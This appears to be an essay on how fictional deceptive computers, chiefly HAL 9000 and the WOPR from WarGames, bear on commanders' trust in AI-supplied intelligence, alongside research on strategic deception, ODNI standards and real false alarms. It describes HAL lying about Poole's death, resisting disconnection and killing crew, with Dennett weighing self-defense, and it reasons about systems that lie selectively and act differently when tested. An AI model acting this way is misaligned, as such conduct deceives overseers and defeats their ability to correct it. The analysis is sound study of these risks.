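# Fictional deceptive AI and trust in machine-supplied intelligence in military crises

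## Lies, errors and trust in an intelligence report

When a computer system reports a threat, the commander has to judge whether the report is true. If it may be false, the commander also has to ask whether it would be a mistake or a lie, because the answer affects how to treat everything the system reports afterwards. Novels and films have focused on the lie for decades. In the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the shipboard computer HAL 9000 reports a fault in a part that turns out to work. Real forces have also had to deal with false machine reports. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described American plans against a Chinese ship that were based on one.

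Many people have seen a computer lie in a film but have never seen a military AI system at work. It is hard to establish whether such films change how these people, or the officials who act for them, treat a real machine's warning, partly because "deception", "error" and "trust" each have several meanings in ordinary speech.

### Deception and error

Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief because the belief serves the deceiver's goal. An error is a false output that serves no goal of the system. Language models sometimes invent facts or citations, which researchers call hallucinations. These count as errors. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also distinguishes deception from error by whether the behavior is strategic.

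The output alone seldom shows whether a false statement is an error or a lie. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that tells a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed evidence but agree with what the user seems to believe, because its training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, which the user's false belief would advance. The output is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues call all three "deception" and the third "strategic deception", and only the third is deception in the narrower sense above. To establish strategic deception, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its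 output on that basis.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a program that an observer could easily mistake for a liar, although nothing in it picks a false report for its effect on anyone's beliefs. The program flips one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on inside information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces an illegal trade and a cover-up. To identify deception, Shkolnikov proposes comparing two falsehoods. A trading system that denies a trade it made protects its gains, while a system that confesses to a trade it never made gains nothing. If the system favors the profitable falsehood over the useless one, the advantage of misleading someone probably plays a part in the choice. Shkolnikov also allows the objective to come from outside the system,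 for example from a prompt. This matters for military systems because a machine could mislead on somebody's instructions.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) summarizes an earlier definition by Ward and colleagues, under which a system can deceive through true statements or strategic omission. For example, a system might correctly report that a navy owned a certain ship but leave out that the navy sold it last year. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed test for fabricated content, but only 18% test for omission. This gap is a problem for intelligence work because writing a summary consists largely of choosing what to leave out.

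An adversary can also cause a false report. If a radar registers a decoy as a real target, the adversary who built the decoy has deceived the commander, while the radar has only made an error.

### From raw reports to an assessment

An intelligence assessment is an analyst's judgment about a situation, given to decision-makers and based on raw reports such as satellite images, radar tracks, intercepted messages or an informant's account. In the United States, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, sets the rules for turning raw reports into assessments. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, including their age, possible bias and "possible denial and deception". Analysts must also distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and weigh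 plausible alternatives.

For a suspect ship, the information might be a shipping record and a photograph of crates. The assumption is that the crates still hold what the record lists. The judgment is that the ship is carrying weapons parts, and one alternative is that the crates hold civilian machine tools.

The analyst also has to state how likely the judgment is. ODNI ties the permitted phrases to seven bands of probability, with a parallel set of synonyms ("remote", "highly improbable" and so on) that analysts should not mix with these:

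| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood. It describes how solid the basis for a judgment is, given the amount and quality of the source material and the analyst's understanding of the topic. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

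People still confuse likelihood with confidence, according to a 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government school for intelligence officers. The paper illustrates the difference with two invented forecasts. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but not with low confidence that it will almost certainly invade, because weak evidence cannot support near-certainty. Likelihood and confidence are distinct, but they depend on the same evidence. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs, the flawed analysis that preceded the 2003 war, used confidence language without explaining it, and later rounds of guidance did not make clear what the levels mean. Some agencies considered the potential for deception when they set a confidence level and others did not. A doubt about whether a machine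 is honest therefore has no fixed place in the finished assessment. It might lower the stated confidence, appear in a note on sources, or be left out.

AI enters this path as decision support, which is software that sorts, summarizes or interprets information for a human who decides. Some of this software is old. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, describe missile-warning systems that identify a launch by fixed rules and pass the result to human operators for validation. They also describe Pathfinder, a tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors into one picture for the command that defends North American airspace. Newer uses are closer to the analyst's own job. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, reported that the National Security Agency hopes to use AI to greatly speed up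 tasks that now take days or weeks. This shift matters for the question of lies because a fixed rule for spotting rocket plumes can be wrong but has no goal that a false alarm would serve, and nobody can assume the same of a system that interprets evidence and writes prose about it.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive to the US intelligence agencies, holds staff accountable for analysis that draws on AI and requires that they be able to challenge and reject a system's output. Agencies must tell recipients of data, for instance with a watermark, when AI produced or substantially shaped it, unless operational or security reasons prevent this. The directive mostly exempts free public tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as the public, so agencies may not have to give notice when an analyst uses a free chatbot. A separate ODNI standard, which Federal News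 Network describes, covers how agencies cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services.

### Four links from a story to a decision

To affect a decision about war, a film has to change what somebody believes about the honesty of AI, and that belief has to change how much the person trusts a particular assessment. The change in trust then has to change how much the person relies on the assessment, and that has to change the military decision. Any of these links can fail even when the others hold.

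It is hard to prove that fictional depictions of AI shape what people believe about it. People who already fear computers may seek out films about treacherous ones, and screenwriters borrow fears the public already has, so a match between films and opinions does not show that the films caused the opinions.

Trust is a person's belief that a source is competent and honest. People who believe in general that AI lies might never apply that belief to a dull piece of software that tracks shipping. Balis and O'Neill, writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, note that the public finds AI in military decision-making less directly threatening than "killer robots". Someone who learned from films to fear armed machines could read a machine-written summary without any suspicion. Suspicion can also be dangerous, because a commander who ignores a true warning can lose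 a fleet. Marusich, Files and colleagues, writing for the US Army Research Laboratory, set the goal of calibrated trust, which means trusting a system as much as its actual trustworthiness warrants.

Reliance means acting on what a source reports, whether or not one claims to trust it. An officer with four minutes and one screen may rely on a system they would criticize in a questionnaire. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes such reliance more likely. Surveys of attitudes therefore cannot replace observations of what people do.

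The last link is between relying on an assessment and making a decision that escalates a conflict, meaning one that raises its violence or stakes. The assessment is one input to that decision, along with lawyers, allies, political aims and human control, the rule that a person and not a machine decides to use a weapon. US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, goes somewhat further. In a statement that Mishra and Reiner quote, it promises a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's nuclear decisions as well as executing them. Escalation can still happen without anyone intending it. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) point out in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that many American command systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an adversary may be unable to tell which of the two an action involves.

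The effect of a film also shrinks at each link in a chain like this. If, for illustration, each of the four links passed on half of the change it received, one-sixteenth of the original change would reach the decision. An experiment that finds a clear effect on beliefs is therefore weak evidence of an effect on wars. But average effects matter less when only a handful of people decide, and one impressionable official in the right post could be enough to change the decision.

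### A flagged ship, in numbers

Arithmetic shows the difference between error and deception. All figures below are illustrative. One ship in 100 carries weapons parts, and a system flags 90% of those ships and 5% of the others.

Out of 10,000 ships, 100 carry parts and the system flags 90 of them. The other 9,900 carry none, and the system flags 495 of those by mistake. That makes 585 flagged ships, of which 90 carry parts:

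P(parts, given a flag) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

The flag has raised the chance that the ship carries parts from 1% to about 15%, which is still "very unlikely" on ODNI's scale. The chance remains low even though nobody has lied, because innocent ships are so common that a small error rate among them produces many more false flags than correct ones.

If a system flags all 10,000 ships for some purpose of its own, and 100 of them carry parts, the chance that a flagged ship carries parts stays at 1%. A flag's value as evidence depends on how much more often it appears when the parts are there than when they are not. That ratio is 90% to 5%, or 18, for the honest system, but only 1 for the system that flags everything, so its flags provide no information.

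An independent check greatly reduces error. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the first system, and its mistakes are independent of the first's. It confirms 81 of the 90 flagged ships that do carry parts, and about 25 of the 495 false flags. A ship that both have flagged therefore carries parts about 77% of the time, which ODNI would call "likely". American nuclear warning follows this logic. Saltini and colleagues report that an alert requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems.

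The calculation holds only if the second check is independent. If that check is an analyst who reads the first system's output, or another program working from the same bad photograph, both can be wrong together and the chance may stay near 15%. Fusion tools such as Pathfinder make independence harder to judge, because a commander who sees only the combined picture may not know how many separate observations went into it.

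In the same calculation, wrongly believing that a source is honest produces a large error. If one honest sensor and the system that flags everything both flag a ship, the chance that they are right is 15%, because only the honest sensor's flag adds information. A commander who believes both are honest will calculate the chance as 77%.

A system that flagged every ship would soon be caught, but a good record is less useful for ruling out selective lying than for ruling out error. If a system handles 1,000 innocent ships without a false flag, its false-flag rate for ships of that sort is probably below 0.3%. This inference assumes that the next ship resembles the last thousand. Suppose a system reports accurately when little depends on the answer, and lies only when a false flag would start a war that serves its goal. Its thousand routine results would look exactly like an honest system's.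 A commander who initially saw a 5% chance that the system was of this sort should still see a 5% chance after the thousandth ship, because an honest system would have produced the same record. Intelligence services have long run double agents on this principle, passing true but minor secrets to the other side so that it will believe a large false one.

Shi and colleagues list comparison across different incentives among the ways to measure strategic deception, but they also cite findings that leading models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Staged emergencies are therefore a less reliable way to test the system. Outside checks avoid this problem as long as the system has no influence over them, but they take time, and missile flight times leave commanders very little.

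## HAL 9000: what the computer says, and why it conceals

The astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey* can check their computer, HAL 9000, against a second machine of the same model on Earth. When the two disagree about a spare part, the crew have to work out whether HAL is right, faulty or lying. Stanley Kubrick directed the film and developed its story with the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, whose novel of the same name came out shortly afterwards. The film leaves the crew's question open, but the novel answers it, and viewers can easily read that answer back into the film.

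The spaceship Discovery is flying to Jupiter with five men aboard. Dave Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, while three scientists hibernate until arrival. The computer HAL 9000 runs the ship. The mission is to follow a radio signal from an alien monolith that American scientists dug up on the Moon. According to Filmsite's *2001*, a detailed synopsis with much of the dialogue, HAL knows this, but Bowman and Poole do not. American officials are already deceiving people before HAL appears in the film. Some Russian scientists have heard about an epidemic at a moon base, which a University of Manchester synopsis of *2001* describes as a cover story.

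### The interview and the questions to Bowman

HAL introduces itself in a BBC television interview, saying, "No 9000 computer has ever made a mistake or distorted information." The claim about mistakes may be true as far as anyone aboard can tell, but the claim about distorting information is harder to defend, because HAL is hiding the purpose of the mission from the two men it works with.

HAL could reply that keeping quiet is not distortion, and the interviewer never asks about the purpose of the mission, so the interview contains concealment but no clear lie. Under Ward and colleagues' broader definition of deception, which includes strategic omission, HAL is already deceiving the crew on behalf of the mission's planners. Bowman tells the interviewer that HAL acts as if it had emotions because its makers programmed it that way to make it easier to talk to.

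A chess game follows. HAL announces a forced mate, and Poole glances at the board, agrees and resigns. HAL misnames one of the moves, saying "Queen to Bishop Three" when the correct notation is Bishop Six. Filmsite takes this as a hint of errors to come, although the mistake may be the filmmakers' and not HAL's. Either way, Poole accepts the result without working through it, which is a small case of automation bias.

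Later, while looking at Bowman's sketches, HAL asks whether he has second thoughts about the mission. It says it suspects there are "some extremely odd things" about the mission, and mentions the rumors of something dug up on the Moon, the tight security, and the three scientists who came aboard already asleep. HAL knows the explanation for all of this, so it is only pretending to be puzzled. Bowman guesses that HAL is working up its crew psychology report. HAL agrees and apologizes for being "a bit silly".

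The dialogue in this scene fits several readings. If Bowman has guessed right, HAL is running a routine test, but the test still works by making him believe that HAL knows as little as he does, which is a mild deception. HAL might also be finding out how much Bowman has already guessed. A more sympathetic viewer could hear HAL inviting Bowman to work out the secret for himself, so that HAL would no longer have to keep it. Filmsite treats the speech as a possible early sign that the strain of keeping secrets is affecting HAL.

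### The AE-35 report

HAL breaks off the conversation to report a fault in the AE-35 unit, part of the system that keeps the ship's antenna pointed at Earth. The unit still works, but HAL predicts that it will fail completely within 72 hours. Bowman goes out in a pod and swaps the unit for a spare, but finds nothing wrong when he tests the original. HAL calls this puzzling. It recommends putting the original back and letting it fail, which would make the cause simple to trace, and adds that the ship can go without communication while the unit is replaced.

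Mission Control then reports that its twin 9000 finds HAL "in error predicting the fault". The controllers doubt the result and promise to cross-check it. When Bowman asks HAL to account for the disagreement, HAL says it "can only be attributable to human error", as such things always have been. Poole asks whether there has ever been even an insignificant computer error in the series, and HAL replies, "None whatsoever."

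If two identical computers reach opposite conclusions from the same data, at least one of them is wrong, and the series no longer has a perfect record. HAL's claim can be true only if someone gave one of the machines bad data or botched the test, which is more or less what HAL asserts. This is possible, but HAL's only evidence for it is the record, which the disagreement has put in doubt.

HAL's original report can be read in three ways. HAL may be right about the unit, but nobody finds out because HAL kills Poole when he goes out to reinstall it. HAL may have made an error, as the twin computer indicates. Or HAL may have invented the fault, and the choice of part suggests a purpose, since losing the antenna would cut the ship off from the people who supervise HAL.

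Bowman and Poole argue about this in a sealed pod, where they believe HAL cannot hear them. Bowman thinks HAL's proposal to put the unit back shows its integrity, because the test would be the surest way to prove HAL wrong. Poole answers, "It would be if he knew he was wrong." His point is that an honest computer would propose the test just as confidently whether or not it had a fault. The proposal is evidence that HAL is sincere, but it doesn't settle whether HAL is correct.

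HAL's proposal to test the unit is weaker evidence than Bowman supposes, even of sincerity. A liar can safely propose a test if it can stop the test before the result comes in, and Poole observes that HAL controls every aspect of the ship's operations. HAL does stop the test, but only after reading the men's lips through the pod window and learning that they will disconnect it if the unit does not fail. By then it has a reason to kill Poole whether or not its first report was a lie.

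Shkolnikov's method of comparing a useful falsehood with a useless one does not settle the matter either. It would require knowing whether HAL would as readily report a false fault in, say, a galley heater, but HAL reports only one fault in the film. Critics interpret that report differently. Filmsite asks whether HAL is correct, mistaken or "deliberately conspiring", then attributes the breakdown to human error in the programming. The philosopher Daniel Dennett treats the report as a mistake. According to a review of *2001* on a University of Maryland, Baltimore County site, Kubrick said he deliberately left questions unanswered to make audiences curious.

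Bowman and Poole are also dishonest in this part of the film. Bowman tells HAL that he is not concerned and is sure HAL is right. The two men then go into the pod on the pretext of checking a faulty transmitter.

### The death of Poole and the pod bay doors

After HAL kills Poole with a pod, Bowman sees the body drifting away and asks what happened. According to the summary on NYU's medical humanities site, HAL replies that it does not know. Since HAL was steering the pod, this is the plainest lie in the film. The lie also serves an obvious goal, because Bowman hurries out after the body without his helmet, and while he is away HAL switches off the life support of the three sleeping scientists.

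When Bowman returns and orders HAL to open the pod bay doors, the computer gives its best-known answer: "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." Although "can't" is a polite word for "won't", HAL is otherwise open in this scene, unlike in the earlier ones. It refuses an order and gives its reasons. In a University of Illinois transcript, HAL explains that "this mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it", and tells Bowman that it knows about the plan to disconnect it and how it knows. Bowman pretends not to know what HAL is talking about.

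In a draft of the screenplay, *2001* (1965), HAL lies at this point. Bowman wants to wake the hibernating crew, and HAL refuses to give him manual control until he threatens to disconnect it. HAL then promises, "I will follow all your orders", but as Bowman starts to revive the crew, it opens the pod bay doors and the air rushes out of the ship. It tells him that the doors have failed and that he was lucky not to be killed. In the finished film, HAL deceives the crew for much of the story, but in this famous scene it keeps the doors shut and tells Bowman why.

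### Clarke's explanation

After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recording by the American official Heywood Floyd reveals the mission's purpose, which only HAL had known during the voyage. Nobody in the film explains why the computer went wrong.

In the novel, Clarke explains that HAL's basic function is to report accurately, but its orders for this mission require it to hide the mission's purpose from Bowman and Poole. He writes that "the conflict between truth, and concealment of truth" is destroying HAL's integrity. HAL begins to make mistakes and, like a neurotic who cannot see his own symptoms, would deny making them. The LitCharts study guide *2001* describes the same sequence, in which HAL has to deceive the crew, feels guilt, and so makes a false prediction about the part.

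On this account the AE-35 report is an error. But Clarke adds that HAL had come to feel the link with Earth as a reproach and was trying to break it, without admitting this even to itself. The false report therefore serves a goal that HAL would sincerely deny having, so it does not fit neatly into either error or deception. HAL's honest denial would mislead anyone who asked whether it was lying.

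The 1965 draft of *2001* makes the order to conceal much more explicit. Poole has heard that the sleeping scientists know something about the mission that he and Bowman do not. Bowman suggests asking the computer, since the planners might keep something from the crew but "they'd never keep anything from Hal". HAL first avoids the question, saying it cannot answer without knowing everything the whole crew knows. Poole then reads out statements for HAL to mark as true or false. HAL confirms four routine facts about the flight, then also confirms a fifth statement, that the mission has no purpose beyond continuing the space program and adding to general knowledge of the planets.

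After the killings, a man named Simonson explains from Earth that HAL was lying. Its makers had given it "reinforced truth programming" on every subject but one, on which they had programmed it to lie for security reasons. Simonson thinks this conflict gave HAL something like neurotic symptoms, which centered on the antenna, perhaps because HAL blamed Earth for its condition. He thinks the threat of disconnection was the final trigger. "We have ordered him to disobey his conscience," Simonson concludes, though he calls the theory very speculative.

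The fault reports also differ. HAL reports two failing antenna units in four days, and both test as sound. Mission Control is fairly relaxed about this, because the latest 9000 computers are known to make "obsessional" errors about a single detail while remaining reliable in everything else. Bowman would rather hand the ship over to computers on Earth, because he thinks the long signal delay is less risky than an unreliable machine on board. Mission Control has begun to discuss the transfer when the picture fades mid-sentence. The third unit has failed, as HAL predicted. Poole decides that HAL was right, Bowman apologizes, and HAL asks whether Bowman's confidence in it is "fully restored". The failure is so convenient for HAL that a reader will suspect HAL of causing it.

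Kubrick and Clarke dropped nearly all of this. They also cut a scene with a second HAL, whose purpose, according to Archives Hub's *Stanley Kubrick*, was to explain the first one's behavior. The cuts make HAL seem more suspicious. In the draft, a false fault report is a familiar defect, so it has an innocent explanation. In the film, the series has never made a mistake, so a false report is much more surprising and gives viewers more reason to look for a motive.

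Clarke's explanation is weak as engineering, because ordinary software routinely withholds information from unauthorized users without breaking down. The draft is more convincing about the crew's position. HAL is built to be truthful but has orders to lie to them about one subject. The crew do not know about this exception, so they cannot know how narrow it is. Once they had proof of one lie, they would have good reason to doubt the fault reports too, even if those were honest.

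### *2010*: an order from Washington

In Peter Hyams's 1984 sequel, *2010: The Year We Make Contact*, Americans travel to Jupiter on a Soviet ship to find out what happened on Discovery. HAL's designer, Dr. Chandra, reactivates the computer and discovers that it had received contradictory orders. An essay on *2001* hosted by the University of Southern California attributes those orders to the National Security Council, which advises the U.S. president on security. Chandra protests that people who find lying easy told HAL to lie, and that HAL did not know how. The first film does not quite bear out this defense, since HAL lies capably when Bowman asks about Poole.

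The two countries on the joint mission are close to war. Before the flight, Floyd has to win over an official named Milson to his plan to travel with the Soviets. Movie Mistakes' *2010* quotes Milson complaining that he has "a president with his finger poised on the button" and must now ask him for a ride with the Russians.

In Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), Americans and Soviets also fly together, but their governments are not on the brink of war, and their rival is a Chinese ship that reaches Jupiter first. Hyams added the threat of war and removed the Chinese ship. The aliens' closing message in the novel gives humanity every world except Jupiter's moon Europa, and Hyams added an instruction to use those worlds in peace. HAL's conflict between accuracy and secrecy is in both versions. Klaes (2020), in *The People's Space Odyssey*, judged the film a flawed but valuable treatment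 of Clarke's ideas.

In the film, HAL's lie and the threat of war both come from the American security establishment, but neither causes the other. HAL never reports on Soviet forces, and nobody makes decisions about the war based on what HAL tells them. *WarGames*, released a year earlier, is much closer to the case of a commander who receives a false warning.

The ending of *2010* bears more directly on honesty. The crew learn that they have two days to get away from Jupiter, and they need HAL's help with a maneuver that will leave HAL behind. They decide to keep the details from the computer, repeating what the planners of the first mission did. Mind Matters' *2010* (2026) opens its commentary on these scenes with that decision. As the launch approaches and HAL questions the plan, Chandra tells it the truth, including that Discovery will probably not survive. HAL goes ahead with the launch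 and thanks him for being honest.

### HAL in Dennett's court

If officials ordered HAL to conceal the truth, they may share the blame for what followed. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett, 1996), a draft written soon after Garry Kasparov's first match against the chess computer Deep Blue, starts from the legal rule that murder requires a guilty mind. The finished chapter was titled *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?* (Dennett, 1997), and the MIT Press Reader later republished it with a new introduction by David Stork, who had edited the original book.

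Dennett grants that Deep Blue has beliefs and aims in a limited sense, because its moves are easiest to predict by assuming that it wants to win and can see threats. But it cannot conceive of cheating. Dennett argues that to be responsible for an act, a system must also have beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. HAL seems to meet this condition. For example, it notices that a situation is new to it and complains that it cannot put certain suspicions out of its mind.

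The same capacity makes HAL able to lie, whereas Deep Blue can only be wrong about a chess position, not misrepresent it to anyone. While Bowman is disconnecting it, HAL says it still has "the greatest enthusiasm and confidence in the mission" and wants to help him. Dennett places this somewhere between sincerity and a desperate ploy. He thinks the doubt is unavoidable, because a being that can mean what it says can also say things it doesn't mean.

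Dennett then considers insanity, brainwashing and duress as excuses a defense lawyer might offer. The only evidence he finds that HAL's reason is impaired is the mistaken fault report, which he considers the weakest point in Clarke's story. HAL stands for "heuristically programmed algorithmic computer", and a heuristic is a shortcut that a program takes because it cannot search every possibility, so it sometimes leads to errors. *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (Dennett and Stork, 2020) cites Alan Turing's 1946 point that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. If that is right, the AE-35 mistake needs no special explanation, because even a healthy HAL would sometimes make mistakes, and the crew's real misfortune was to believe it was infallible.

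Duress is a better defense for HAL. HAL believed it faced death, and Dennett suggests that this might be enough to justify self-defense. Dennett would also argue that Bowman committed assault, not murder, because he removed HAL's memory blocks without smashing them and somebody could put them back.

Dennett quotes Clarke's passage about truth and concealment to ask whether a computer could be conscious. He does not consider whether the fault report was a lie, or whether the officials who gave the order were to blame. Stork comes closer to the second question in the introduction, where he expects that for quite some time the guilty mind that matters will belong to a human villain who uses AI.

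### Which HAL people remember

Dennett and Stork remember HAL mainly as a killer. Other writers focus on its refusal to obey or its voice. Which trait a writer emphasizes affects what a reader would conclude about a real system.

HAL's refusal to open the pod bay doors comes up in discussions of control. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* reported that *2001* is one of the favorite examples of David Gunkel, a scholar who writes about the moral and legal status of robots. The station picked out the pod bay doors scene, which raises the question of who is responsible for a machine that will not obey. HAL's honesty has little bearing on that question.

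Walsh's (2020) article on *2001* for the Australian screen museum ACMI uses the same line as its title but focuses on the voice of the actor Douglas Rain, whose "deeply unsettling performance" is paired with impassive red lenses. HAL sounds the same when it wishes Poole a happy birthday, reports the fault and refuses to open the doors, so the crew cannot tell from its tone whether a statement is true. Readers of a written assessment face the same problem, because the prose can be equally smooth in the well-founded parts and the unfounded ones.

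In the *Mind Matters* commentary of February 2026, by contrast, concealment is the trait that matters, and the people are the ones concealing.

Officials can fear, independently of HAL, that a system will not act when they need it. Ma (2026) reported the Pentagon official Emil Michael's account of how defense leaders realized that the AI company Anthropic had become indispensable, and of the risk he saw of losing access to its technology. That worry resembles the scene in which HAL refuses to open the pod bay doors, except that a company would be withholding the service, while HAL makes the decision itself. It has little in common with HAL's AE-35 report, because an official who fears losing a system assumes its output is worth having.

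In June 2025, the House Select Committee (2025) on competition with China held a hearing on AI. Its chairman, John Moolenaar, opened by comparing the contest to the space race. Zvi recounts in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix*. In that film, machines keep most of humanity in a simulated world they believe is real, a far larger deception than anything HAL attempts.

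These examples are too few to show which memory of HAL is most common, but they do show that "HAL" is an ambiguous warning. An official who remembers HAL refusing to open the pod bay doors will want a way to override the machine, but may still believe everything it reports. Only an official who remembers HAL's false report of a fault in the AE-35 unit has a reason to have another person check what the machine reports.

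## WarGames: from President Reagan's question to the promise of human control

In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a military computer shows American commanders a Soviet nuclear attack that is not happening, and they have minutes to decide whether to fire back. John Badham directed it from a script by Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes. In *Falken's Maze*, Grasso (2016) credits the film with giving mainstream audiences their first glimpse of computer technology that would soon be part of their lives. President Ronald Reagan saw it on its opening weekend, and several writers trace a presidential directive to the question he then asked his top general.

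### The game on the warning screens

The film opens with two officers in a missile silo receiving what they take for a real order to launch. One of them refuses to turn his key until he has spoken to somebody by phone. The order was a test, and 22% of the crews failed to launch. John McKittrick, a civilian who runs the computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), persuades the government to replace the silo crews with a computer called the WOPR (War Operation Plan Response), which constantly simulates wars. The president would still decide whether to launch, and the computer would then launch the missiles. General Beringer, who commands NORAD, does not trust it.

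David Lightman, a teenager in Seattle, then gets into the WOPR by phone. Purdue cyberTAP's *War Games and Grim Warnings* recounts that he is looking for an unreleased video game and stumbles on a hidden way in. He chooses a game called Global Thermonuclear War and plays the Soviet side. The WOPR runs the game on the big screens at NORAD, where the officers see Soviet missiles heading for the United States and prepare to respond. The technical staff soon discover that it is a simulation. But the WOPR keeps playing after Lightman has hung up. It shows Soviet bombers and submarines on the move, so Beringer raises the alert.

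By the time the screens show an all-out attack, the officers have good reasons to believe it. They think they have been in a real crisis for days, so an attack looks like the next step, and the picture on the screens is detailed and consistent. McKittrick also checks the system and reports that nothing indicates a simulation and that everything is working perfectly. He is right that the equipment works, but it is accurately displaying the WOPR's game, and his check only detects malfunctions, not false data.

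Stephen Falken, the scientist who designed the WOPR, arrives with Lightman and has no proof either, so he argues from the enemy's motives. He asks Beringer whether the Soviets would really attack without provocation, using so many weapons that the United States would have to annihilate them. He also tells Beringer that the general is listening to a machine. Beringer advises the president to wait, and his staff phone the bases where the first warheads are due to land. The people at the bases are still on the line after the screens show the impacts.

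The phone calls are the only independent evidence in this scene. Beringer can wait for them because the United States would still have missile submarines at sea after a real attack. A commander who expected to lose every weapon in the first strike would have found it much harder to follow Falken's advice. The WOPR then tries to find the launch codes and fire the missiles itself. It stops only after Lightman and Falken get it to play tic-tac-toe against itself and it learns that some games have no winner.

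It is unclear whether the WOPR deceives anyone. It says its goal is to win the game, and a false belief at NORAD would advance the game. But when Lightman asks whether this is a game or real, it replies, "What's the difference?" Nothing in the film shows it choosing images for their effect on the officers. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, a study of automated nuclear threats, describe it as a computer that comes to believe its simulation is real. On that reading, the attack shown on the screens is an error, unlike HAL's lie about Poole's death.

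### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

NORAD had already mistaken a simulation for an attack. On November 9, 1979, its computers reported a large Soviet missile strike. GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found in 1981 that test data had accidentally entered the live warning system. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, a National Security Archive collection of declassified records, traces the false alarm to software that simulated a Soviet attack, which reached the live displays during routine testing of an overworked computer system. It corrects the common story that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

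*A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) explains that the operators found the alarm so convincing because it had the pattern of an all-out attack on command centers, bombers and land-based missiles, and did not seem to be a local glitch. Earlier false warnings had looked odd. Test data for a warning system is useful only if it resembles a real attack, but that resemblance also makes it more dangerous if it leaks into the live warning system.

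According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015), missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Six minutes into the alarm, satellite data failed to confirm the attack. NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979) records that defense officials soon told reporters the military had taken the alert "skeptically" and had not thought it urgent enough to notify top officials. These officials had an interest in sounding calm, but both accounts can be largely true, because forces can take precautions against an attack that their commanders doubt.

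A faulty chip caused the alarms of June 1980. To check its communication lines, NORAD regularly sent out messages in the same format as real warnings, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with other digits. Kimball (2019) recounts that on June 3 a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to tell him that the computers showed 2,200 Soviet missiles. (The National Security Archive's account places this call during the 1979 alarm.) The displays at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed launches, but data directly from the sensors did not confirm any.

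Three days later the computers produced almost the same data again. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), addressed to Brzezinski, reports that some bomber crews started their engines but the airborne command post did not move, and that officers kept the alarm from escalating to a threat conference. They had probably learned from the first alarm to doubt the second. Their doubt was correct on June 6, but it would have slowed them down if the warning had been real. In 1985 testimony, GAO blamed a 46-cent chip and lax test procedures, said the repairs cost over $16 million, and judged that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

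The best-known doubter was Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. On September 26, 1983, less than four months after *WarGames* opened, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Petrov, the key officer on duty, judged this a computer error and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. He later explained that the system had shown only five missiles, and that he expected a real first strike to involve far more.

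Falken doubts the attack because it is too big to make sense, while Petrov doubted his because it was too small. Both were right, but a commander who accepted both arguments could dismiss an attack of almost any size. The American alarms ended on stronger evidence, when satellites and other sensors did not show the missiles that the computers were reporting. No one needed to suspect a machine of lying in any of these cases.

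### From Camp David to NSDD-145

The Reagans watched films most weekends. The White House log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), lists *Return of the Jedi* for June 2, *The Star Chamber* for June 3 and *WarGames* for Saturday, June 4, at Camp David. Lasker had arranged the *WarGames* screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie 'WarGames' Inspired Ronald Reagan's Cybersecurity*, he explains that the Reagans had been regular dinner guests of his parents and that he called Nancy Reagan's office shortly before the film came out.

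Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was in the room, told the magazine that everyone was quiet when the film ended. Nancy Reagan spoke first and asked, "Could that really happen?" Weinberg understood her to mean the computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear disaster. The president's doctor said it could, because he had done it himself. He then explained that he meant the scene in which Lightman uses the ring top of a soda can to make a free call from a payphone.

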